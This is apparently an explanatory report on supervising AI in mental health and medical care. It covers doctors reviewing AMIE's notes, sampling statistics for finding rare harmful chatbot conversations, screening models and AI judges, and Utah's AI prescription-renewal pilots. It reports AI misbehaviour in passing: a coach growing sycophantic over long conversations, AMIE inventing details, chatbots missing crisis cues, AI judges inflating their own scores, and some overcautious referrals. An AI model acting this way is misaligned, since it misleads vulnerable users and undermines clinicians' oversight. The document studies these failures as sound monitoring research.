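Google tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of early-career doctors and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. The 20 supervising doctors did not know whether a person or an AI had written the notes. They accepted AMIE's message to the patient, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Supervising AMIE took a doctor about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

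Independent doctors compared the notes before and after the supervising doctors edited them, and found that the edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They judged the supervising doctor's decision favourably in only half of the cases. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, which left limited room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that the two sets of doctors may have had different ideas of what the notes were for. Still, the experiment gives little evidence that a doctor's approval makes the diagnosis more accurate, although approval does make a person responsible for the diagnosis.

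Reviewing the notes was tiring too. AMIE's notes were longer than the human clinicians' notes, and doctors took slightly longer to review them. But the doctors consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or misremembered. In one case, AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A supervisor who saw only the note could not have caught this, so supervisors need easy access to the transcript.

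The arrangement is harder to apply to counselling. A medical consultation mostly starts with gathering information and ends with advice, so the advice can wait for a doctor. In counselling, the conversation is the treatment, and a clumsy reply to someone describing an assault does harm immediately. It is also hard to tell which replies count as advice. Even in medicine, three raters who looked for personal medical advice in 1,309 of AMIE's earlier replies agreed only 80% of the time.

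A clinician could still approve the parts of counselling that are decided in advance. Heinz imagines a therapist assigning a patient an exposure exercise, such as staying in a crowded shop until the fear subsides, which the patient then does with Therabot's help. The therapist has already chosen the exercise and judged the patient ready for it, leaving fewer decisions to the chatbot. Once a week, the therapist could read a summary of the conversations and approve the next exercise. At ten minutes per user each week, these reviews would take about 67,000 hours for 100,000 users over four weeks, a little over a third of the time needed to read and judge every reply.

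The weekly summary would have a similar weakness to a trainee's account of her own sessions. A chatbot that missed a hint of suicidal thoughts during a conversation may also leave it out of the summary, so the therapist would need to read some of the transcripts. A user in danger on Tuesday also cannot wait for a summary on Friday. A service that relied on approving plans would need a separate way to detect emergencies as they happened, with somebody on duty to respond.

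## How many AI conversations must people read to find rare harm?

A service that cannot read every message can read a sample, as supervisors do with recordings and 988 centres do with their contacts. A small sample is enough to judge ordinary quality but is much less useful for finding rare harm, because it will usually contain none.

### Reading at random

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations a month, and in one of every 10,000 it does something harmful, such as encouraging a suicidal user to hide his plans from his family. That makes 100 harmful conversations a month. This rate is invented. For comparison, staff in the Therabot trial corrected about one reply in 2,100, though a reply can need correcting without being harmful.

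If p is the share of conversations that are harmful, a conversation picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one harmful conversation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.0001 and ten minutes' reading per conversation, the results are as follows:

| Conversations read | Hours of reading | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
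|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 167 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,667 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 3 |

Reading 30,000 conversations in four weeks would take about 42 people, each reading for 30 hours a week. They would find about three of the month's 100 harmful conversations, and nobody would follow up the other 97. This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they missed 30% of them, as the radiologists did when cancer was rare, they would need to read about 43,000 conversations for the same 95% chance of finding at least one.

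### What a clean sample shows

Reviewers who find no harm can use the same formula to work out how common it could still be. They set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the harm rate p at which a sample of n conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing no harm. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than three conversations per 1,000. A service with a million conversations a month could therefore still have up to about 3,000 harmful ones each month.

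*Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial of a generative version of Woebot, a chatbot that uses CBT techniques. Afterwards, the team read all 2,207 replies the AI had generated. None gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, so the team reported that its safeguards were 100% successful. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.14%, or one reply in about 740. If Woebot had failed as often as staff corrected Therabot, the team would still have had a 35% chance of finding no failures.

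Even that limit is too favourable, because the rule assumes that failures are independent. Four of Woebot's replies were undesirable without breaking a rule, and three of those were Spanish replies to one user in a single session. If failures cluster in the same way, 2,207 replies to 81 people are less informative than 2,207 replies that each went to a different person. If we count people instead of replies, the result is compatible with nearly 4% of users encountering a failure.

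The fourth undesirable reply, to a user with a hangover, was that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Reviewers passed it because no rule forbade it. When reviewers find no failures in a sample, they can put an upper limit only on the rate of the kinds of failure they were looking for.

Somebody must also have examined every conversation in the sample. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' publication that more than 1.5 million people used the chatbot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. Dividing three by 1.5 million would be wrong here because the company relied on users' reports, surveys and reviews of conversations in which its software had detected worrying language. It could have missed a user who came to harm and told nobody.

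### Adding a screening model

A screening model can read all million conversations and flag those that people should check. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, it would sort the month's conversations like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
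| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers need about 1,680 hours to read the flagged conversations, a third of the time needed for the random sample of 30,000, and they find 90 harmful conversations instead of three. This is a strong reason for any service of this size to use screening.

However, only one flag in 112 is correct. OpenAI has the same difficulty measuring rare mental health emergencies. A footnote in its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

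Published accuracy figures can hide this problem. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter that detected suicide risk with 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity. Seven in eight of its flags were correct on a test set where roughly one in seven cases involved suicide risk. With the same accuracy on the million conversations above, it would catch 97 of the 100 harmful ones but raise about 22,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 230 would be correct.

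Screening greatly reduces the amount of reading, but it does not solve the problem of reviewers' attention either, because they still spend most of their time on harmless conversations. At ten minutes per conversation, someone reading the 10,089 flagged conversations would find a harmful one about every 19 hours. A reviewer reading every Therabot message would have found a reply to correct more often than that.

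### Measuring what the model misses

The ten harmful conversations that the model missed are spread among 989,911 unflagged ones, about one in 99,000. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has a 1% chance of containing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, people would have to read more than 250,000 conversations, which would take over 40,000 hours.

A clean sample of 1,000 therefore can't show whether the screening model is excellent or nearly useless. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or about 2,970, could be harmful. The model caught 90 harmful conversations, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from 3%, if it missed 2,970, to 100%, if it missed none.

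Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Beyond Simulations*, a study of Ash, a therapy chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six researchers work for the company. The team took 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. An AI judge, a language model that rates another system's conversations, checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not.

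In September 2025, a conversation went to clinicians if any one of the four checks flagged it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers required three flags for the December batch. Over both months, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three, all involving self-harm, were failures.

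To find out what the judge was missing, clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing its ratings. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each. Zero failures in 600 conversations puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5%, which would still allow 5,000 failures in a million conversations.

Those six conversations are the random sample's only evidence of how Ash handles danger. The judge's sensitivity was 100%, but the 95% confidence interval went down to 54%. A chatbot that failed to offer help in a third of such conversations would still have a 9% chance of offering it in all six. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample could not detect rare but serious misses.

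Reading conversations just below the threshold made better use of clinicians' time, because misses are more likely there than among conversations the judge never flagged. None of the 318 September conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice was a failure, which puts the failure rate in that group below about 0.94%. But a model that does not detect a kind of danger at all will give it a low score, not a borderline one. One Ash user made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The safety classifier missed later messages that used the code, though the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

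Another easy test is to run the screening model on invented harmful conversations. If it flags 270 out of 300, it probably catches between 86% and 93% of conversations like those. It may catch a smaller share of real harmful conversations, since few test writers would think of a private code of shapes and colours.

### Grow Therapy's system

Grow Therapy is an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Its AI coach, which talks to clients between therapy appointments, held 352,649 conversations in about ten months. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of oversight.

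The company calls the first layer preventive design. Psychologists wrote instructions for the coach to help clients practise skills and to refer them to their therapist for questions about diagnosis or medication. Before releasing a new version, staff test it on simulated conversations, which an AI judge scores. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking more medication than prescribed. Staff also test whether the coach treats harmless conversations as emergencies.

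In the second layer, a separate model checks the client's message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home, while the coach writes its reply. If the concern is mild, the system asks the client about it and suggests resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis number and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether the client can use the coach again. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off. The alert appears in the therapist's online portal, so at night the crisis number may be the client's only immediate protection. But the therapist who receives the alert knows the client, which no general-purpose chatbot can offer.

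In the third layer, another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and clinicians read some of the conversations. They prioritise those with a safety alert, and read low-scoring and unusually long ones more often than the rest. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

Clinicians confirmed lower quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. This shows that the scores are useful, but not that they catch most of the problems. Suppose the model flags 100 out of 1,000 conversations, and clinicians judge 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others to be poor. The model then flags 20 poor conversations and misses 45, more than two-thirds of the poor ones. In the worked example, by contrast, flagged conversations were nearly 900 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones. The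 fourfold ratio could also be inflated if clinicians saw the automated scores before judging the conversations.

Human review led to two repairs. In one, the company adjusted the safety model's thresholds after clinicians noticed that it was unnecessarily sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services. Scult and colleagues say that this reduced the interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real danger. The reduction is easy to check, but checking detection requires knowing how many emergencies the system misses, and they publish no miss rate.

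Reviewers also found that the coach agreed too readily with clients about other people in their lives. The company traced this sycophancy to the coach's memory. As the client's version of events built up over many turns, the coach increasingly adopted the client's emotional stance. Engineers reduced how much of the earlier conversation the coach could use, and its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

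These repairs are good evidence for human review, because somebody had to notice a pattern across conversations that might each have looked acceptable. But they concern fairly common faults, so neither shows that the system would find a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. A fault that affects one in 20 has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in a random sample of about 60.

Scult and colleagues also report that, according to automated scoring, clients used more positive or hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations. But a client may well feel more hopeful after a coach has taken their side in an argument. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. Scult and colleagues do not say how many conversations clinicians read.

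### Do AI judges agree with clinicians?

Slingshot and Grow Therapy use AI judges to decide what clinicians read. Pillai and colleagues found that a small model was too inaccurate to judge individual sessions led by human therapists. Several teams have since compared AI judges with human raters on the same AI counselling.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a set of simulated conversations and scoring rules from the company Spring Health. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) looked at replies to users with delusions or hallucinations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) compared an AI judge with 27 clinicians, and *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared three AI judges with one psychologist.

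| Source | What they rated | Agreement between people | Agreement between AI judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | Chatbot safety in 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk | 0.77 | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Reese and colleagues | 64 replies to simulated users with psychosis | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* | Concerning behaviour by chatbots | 0.41 | 0.49 |
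| Keeman and Keeman | Whether a crisis was present, in 173 exchanges | Only one psychologist | 0.49 to 0.67 |
| Keeman and Keeman | Empathy in the same exchanges | Only one psychologist | 0.02 to 0.35 |

The teams measured agreement with different statistics, all of which have a maximum of 1. In the first and third rows, the AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a later version of Spring Health's test, also reports agreement of at least 0.77 between experts and AI judges.

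AI judges can agree with clinicians overall and still miss the most serious cases. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the four AI judges agreed with only 77% to 85% of clinicians' ratings of high potential for harm. The test also favoured the judges, because such ratings made up nearly a quarter of the total. In Keeman and Keeman's study, the psychologist identified a crisis in about 12 of the 173 exchanges, and each judge missed two or three. On these figures, the 90% sensitivity in the worked example is a little optimistic for a general-purpose model.

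The judges in Keeman and Keeman's study were better at detecting a crisis than at rating how the chatbot handled it. In one test, a user had the means of self-harm within reach. The chatbot was warm, but it offered no crisis resources and did not involve the parent who was there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it full marks for both empathy and crisis handling. Across all 3,000 messages in the study, Gemini marked the chatbot as failing in 9.7% of crisis exchanges, while Anthropic's Claude marked it as failing in 30.8%. Gemini also scored its own replies almost a full point higher on a five-point scale than the other judges did.

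Averaging the scores of several judges still gave that exchange more than 3 out of 5 for crisis handling. Reese and colleagues found that a majority vote of three judges did no better than the best single judge. Their best judge was another version of Gemini, so a company has to test the exact model on the exact questions it will answer, rather than choose a judge by its maker.

Empathy is the hardest quality to judge, because flattery can look like warmth. Keeman and Keeman's judges often gave 4 or 5 to replies that the psychologist considered hollow and scored 1 or 2. This evidence is limited, because the psychologist had helped to design the scale and works for the same company, which also publishes its own AI judge. But Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, using three human experts and four AI judges. The AI judges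 gave inflated scores. They were reliable on informativeness and guidance, less reliable on empathy, and sometimes unreliable on safety.

One remedy is to score sycophancy separately, as Grow Therapy does. In one of its mock conversations, a coach encouraged a client to drop a friend who has bipolar disorder. The automated evaluator rated the coach's empathy as good but marked the conversation as unacceptably sycophantic.

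An AI judge that scores too high can still be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot. In *Mind Companion* (2026), an AI judge gave one system 6.65 where experts gave it 5.30, but it ranked the systems in the same order as the experts. Inflated scores are more of a problem when a company sends clinicians only conversations that score below a fixed cutoff, because fewer will fall below it.

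Clinicians' judgments are an uncertain standard too, because clinicians often disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies on eight qualities after a 90-minute training session. Their agreement was poor on all eight (intraclass correlations of 0.09 to 0.30), and replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed about a response 71% to 77% of the time.

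Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement was about policy. One wanted the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. An average of their scores represents neither view. A company could settle this by deciding whether it wants the reminder and then asking reviewers only whether the chatbot gave it. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians, who agreed much more closely, answered 30 specific questions of this kind, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts.

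### Which conversations to read

No single way of choosing conversations is enough, so a service should combine several. With a million conversations a month and about 2,000 hours of clinicians' time, which is the work of about 17 people, it could divide the reading as follows:

| Sample | Conversations | Hours | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the screening model | 10,089 | 1,680 | Finding users who may need help |
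| Just below the threshold | 600 | 100 | Checking whether the threshold is too high |
| Random, from all conversations | 600 | 100 | Finding faults that affect at least one conversation in 200 |
| Long conversations, at 30 minutes each | 240 | 120 | Finding faults that build up gradually |

A company with fewer clinicians could raise the threshold, as Slingshot did, but it would miss more harm. Clinicians should also read any conversation that a user or therapist complains about, whatever its score. They should read the random sample without seeing the automated scores, as Slingshot's clinicians did, so that their ratings independently check the AI judge. Repeating this every month would show whether the judge's scores still matched clinicians' ratings after an update to the judge or the counselling model.

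Long conversations need their own sample because chatbots can behave differently in them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as one area where ChatGPT's safeguards need strengthening. Grow Therapy's sycophancy also developed over many turns, so a reviewer who read only the last few messages might have missed it.

Danger can also build up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless without the context of an earlier conversation. ChatGPT can now use short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. In OpenAI's own tests, these notes improved the rate of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%.

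A service could shorten its coach's memory to limit sycophancy, as Grow Therapy did, and still have a separate safety model read the whole history. Human reviewers need the history too. A sample of single conversations will rarely include two from the same person, so a service should also pick some users at random and have a clinician read all their recent conversations in order.

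## How do trainees earn autonomy, and could an AI system earn it the same way?

A service that reads only a sample of conversations is trusting its AI system with the rest. In medical training, the formal decision to trust a junior doctor in this way is called entrustment. It allows the doctor to perform a named task at a stated level of supervision.

### Entrustment in medical training

Olle ten Cate, who studies medical education in Utrecht, proposed in 2005 that supervisors assess trainees on pieces of real clinical work, which he called entrustable professional activities, instead of on long lists of abilities. Ten Cate and Taylor, in *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, define one as a unit of practice that supervisors can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the necessary competence. "Managing patients with cataract" qualifies, but "interpersonal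 skills" does not, because it describes a person's abilities rather than a task. The task must have a clear beginning and end and make a real contribution to care. If a senior doctor always checks a student's diagnosis before anyone acts on it, supervisors have not yet entrusted the student with diagnosis.

A full description of the task covers what it includes, what could go wrong, what evidence justifies handing it over and how long the permission lasts. It also gives the level of supervision:

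| Level | What the trainee may do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Watch someone else do the task |
| 2 | Do it with a supervisor in the room |
| 3 | Do it with a supervisor close by, who comes if needed |
| 4 | Do it unsupervised |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees |

Each trainee has a separate level of autonomy for each task, so she might run a routine clinic alone but still need a surgeon beside her in the operating theatre. Her level can also fall when her surroundings change. An obstetrics trainee trusted with complicated births at a general hospital may need closer supervision again, at least for a while, after moving to a centre that takes only the most complex cases.

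Supervisors make small decisions to trust trainees every day, for example when they send a trainee to admit one patient and agree to review the case in the morning. A formal decision ("from now on you may always see these patients on your own") also covers future patients. Ten Cate and Taylor therefore want several kinds of evidence behind it, including direct observation, case discussions and reports from colleagues. For smaller tasks, Utrecht's medical school requires two recent satisfactory observations and two satisfactory discussions before a student can move to level 3. In the discussions, the supervisor asks about rare findings and complications as well as the ordinary case. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

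When deciding whether to trust a trainee, supervisors look for reliability, integrity, humility and agency as well as skill. Agency means acting when something needs doing, even if it is not strictly one's job. Humility includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. A skilled trainee who hides her doubts may be more dangerous than a less skilled one who asks for help.

Permission can also expire. Doctors need to practise some tasks every week or month to stay safe, but can go years without practising others. A doctor who returns to a task after a long gap should work under supervision until she earns trust again, although a medical school cannot enforce this after she graduates.

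### Judgement and counted hours

Entrustment depends on supervisors' judgement, which has known weaknesses. Ten Cate and Taylor note that supervisors tend to promote struggling trainees when they lack enough evidence to fail them. Asking supervisors how much supervision a trainee needs seems to help. In *Can I leave the theatre?*, Weller and colleagues (2014) found that anaesthetists gave more reliable ratings when they judged this than when they graded the performance in the usual way. Even so, one supervisor's opinion of one case is weak evidence of how later cases will go.

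Counting cases avoids that problem, but some trainees need more cases than others to become competent. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study of doctors learning colonoscopy, for whom the usual requirement was 140 supervised procedures. It took 500 before all of them reached a 90% success rate, so a service that stopped supervising at 140 would have trusted some of them far too early.

Counselling relies heavily on this sort of count. California, for example, requires 3,000 hours of supervised experience before it licenses a clinical counsellor. Candidates also need a degree and must pass examinations, and their supervisors can hold them back. But the licence also covers tasks a counsellor may never have practised. A counsellor could complete the hours without ever helping a client who had a suicide plan, then see such a client alone once licensed. Much of the supervision also relies on the counsellor's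 own account of her sessions. Entrustment would require somebody to observe her handling suicide risk before she did it alone.

### Does closer supervision prevent doctors' errors?

The best-known randomised trial, by Finn and colleagues (2018), covered 1,259 patients at a large American teaching hospital over nine months. Each of the 22 senior doctors worked under two arrangements in random order. In one, they joined the trainees' daily rounds on patients already in the hospital. In the other, they stayed away from those rounds but were available.

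In one trial, trainees' teams made 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without it. This difference of about 15% was not statistically significant, so closer supervision may have had a useful benefit or none. Both levels of supervision were fairly high, because senior doctors were within reach either way, so the trial does not show that trainees could safely work alone.

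When a senior doctor was present on rounds, the most junior doctors spoke less and trainees felt less autonomous. Kerlin and colleagues (2013) tested night-time supervision among 1,598 patients in an intensive care unit. Patients did not leave intensive care sooner or die less often when a specialist stayed in the hospital overnight than when trainees could reach one by telephone.

These results support giving trainees more autonomy, because they have to learn to work alone and letting them do so may reduce safety only slightly. That argument is weaker for an AI system, which learns nothing from working unsupervised. A company would reduce supervision to save money or serve more people, and would have to justify the risk by those benefits.

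### Applying entrustment to AI tools

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), by Gin, O'Sullivan, Ten Cate and four colleagues, adapts the idea to AI tools used in training health professionals. They propose choosing a specific task and judging the tool on its ability (accuracy at the task), integrity (transparency and honesty) and benevolence (fit with ethical principles). They also propose an entrustment scale for AI. Their examples include screening medical school applications and assessing the quality of feedback to trainees. A mistake in these tasks can be unfair to an applicant, but it does not put a patient in immediate danger.

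In counselling, reviewers could assess ability by reading conversations. Integrity would include whether the system tells users that it is an AI, and whether it ever claims to have alerted someone when it has not. Benevolence is harder to judge. A chatbot can explain CBT accurately while encouraging a lonely user to keep talking to it rather than ring a friend, and a reviewer who checked only its explanations would approve it. It therefore makes sense to set a separate requirement for each quality, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another.

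### Utah's test with prescriptions

The clearest real test of earned autonomy for an AI system in health care is in Utah, though it involves prescriptions rather than counselling. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to process renewals of about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change the treatment or renew a controlled substance.

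Utah law normally forbids an AI system from authorising a prescription renewal, so the state agreed not to enforce the relevant rules for 12 months. Federal law does not allow it either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the title. It sets out three phases:

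| Phase | Who is covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Some accounts of phase one differ from the signed agreement, which counts 250 patients across all drugs. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, states that doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drug, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviewed renewals.

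The difference matters because a drug that few patients take could reach phase two almost untested. If requests were spread evenly over 190 drugs, only about four of the first 250 patients would be taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all increase the risk of bleeding. Four correct decisions would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that was wrong half the time would still get all four right about once in 16 attempts.

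A run of 250 faultless cases would not prove that the system was safe overall, either. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. In a service that handled 100,000 renewals, that would be 1,200 mistakes. If the next 1,000 cases were also faultless, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%, or 240 mistakes.

### What the doctors found

The first 250 cases were not faultless. Utah published results from the first five months in May 2026. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. In the other 28%, the AI passed the case to a doctor, who considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

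| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought it overcautious) |

When a doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, a second doctor looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two thought renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This measure is lenient because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, and so could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

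In the remaining 3%, about 22 of every 1,000 requests, neither doctor was ready to approve the renewal. Phase one prevented those renewals from going straight to a pharmacy. In phase three, reviewers reading 5% to 10% of renewals would see only one or two of the 22, and only afterwards. The consequences might be mild. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and said that Doctronic had rated the disagreements as a minor-to-moderate risk at most.

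The doctors work with Doctronic, which may give them a reason to be generous, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new illness, they might not have been able to tell. Supervisors have the same problem when they rely on a trainee's account.

An earlier, higher figure shows why entrustment is tied to a named task. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had previously said the AI matched doctors' prescription recommendations in more than 99% of cases. That figure probably comes from a study in Doctronic's application, in which the AI's treatment plans aligned with doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions, which is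 what the system was given to do. On renewals, the first doctor agreed with the system 91% of the time.

It is unclear whether 91% is good enough, because the agreement lists how often reviewers agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Doctors also disagree with each other. In *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. In its guidance for new pilots, *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside a measured rate for pairs of humans.

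That is a fairer comparison than a fixed target, but the same rate can carry different risks. Doctors may disagree over borderline cases in no particular pattern, while an AI system that has misunderstood one drug interaction could make the same mistake with every patient taking those drugs.

### The medical board objects

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a side effect. They said patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

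The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. This was a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) made that point in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous" after the early cases.

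The criticism led to changes. Utah set up a joint working group with the board and began an independent evaluation, which the legal scholar Michelle Mello had criticised the original plan for lacking, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding before each renewal, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Any sign of bleeding would send the case to a doctor.

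This is close to entrustment as ten Cate and Taylor describe it, where supervision depends on the task's risk. It also shows that a list of tasks drawn up in advance can miss risks. Experts had removed several risky drugs before the launch, but not flecainide.

The memo also describes what a system can miss without a patient's full medical record. For example, a patient taking an antidepressant may not mention a later diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician free of charge, without making either compulsory.

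Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, seven months into the programme. The original term ran until October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to a year. That month, Utah approved three more health AI pilots. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that these could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. In its presentation to the board, the state also raised the possibility of licensing AI systems after a monitored "digital residency".

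### Psychiatric renewals

Utah's agreements also cover mental health care. One is for a youth therapy programme that some schools were testing in April, Axios reported. Another allows Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, to renew psychiatric prescriptions with AI. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this pilot had not started by 2 December 2026, but that Legion planned to launch it by the end of the year. The AI will ask patients how they are doing and renew drugs such as common antidepressants at the same dose. Patients must be stable, be under a psychiatrist's care and have had no psychiatric hospital stays in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

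Unlike Doctronic, Legion has pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they check in advance, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they check afterwards. Monthly sampling follows. Doctronic would have failed with either its 91% or the more lenient 97%.

To pass the first stage, Legion can have at most four disagreements with doctors in 250 requests. A system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. The test also counts a disagreement about paperwork the same as a missed warning of suicide.

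Legion's rules are stricter for such warnings. The AI must hand over any case with signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. But a handover protects the patient only if someone responds. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours, which is too slow for a patient who mentions suicidal thoughts on a Friday night.

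### An illustrative ladder for AI counselling

A similar ladder for AI counselling could give the system more autonomy one task at a time. The version here is an illustration, and its thresholds are invented and untested.

For each task, clinicians would start by reviewing every reply before it was sent. They would then move to reading every conversation the same day, after the replies had gone out, and finally to using a screening model and random samples. To reach the next stage, the system would need a run of conversations without a serious error, such as dangerous advice or a missed hint of suicide, as defined by clinicians beforehand. The percentages are the highest error rates consistent with such a run, by the rule of three.

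| Task | To move to post-send review | To move to sampling |
|---|---|---|
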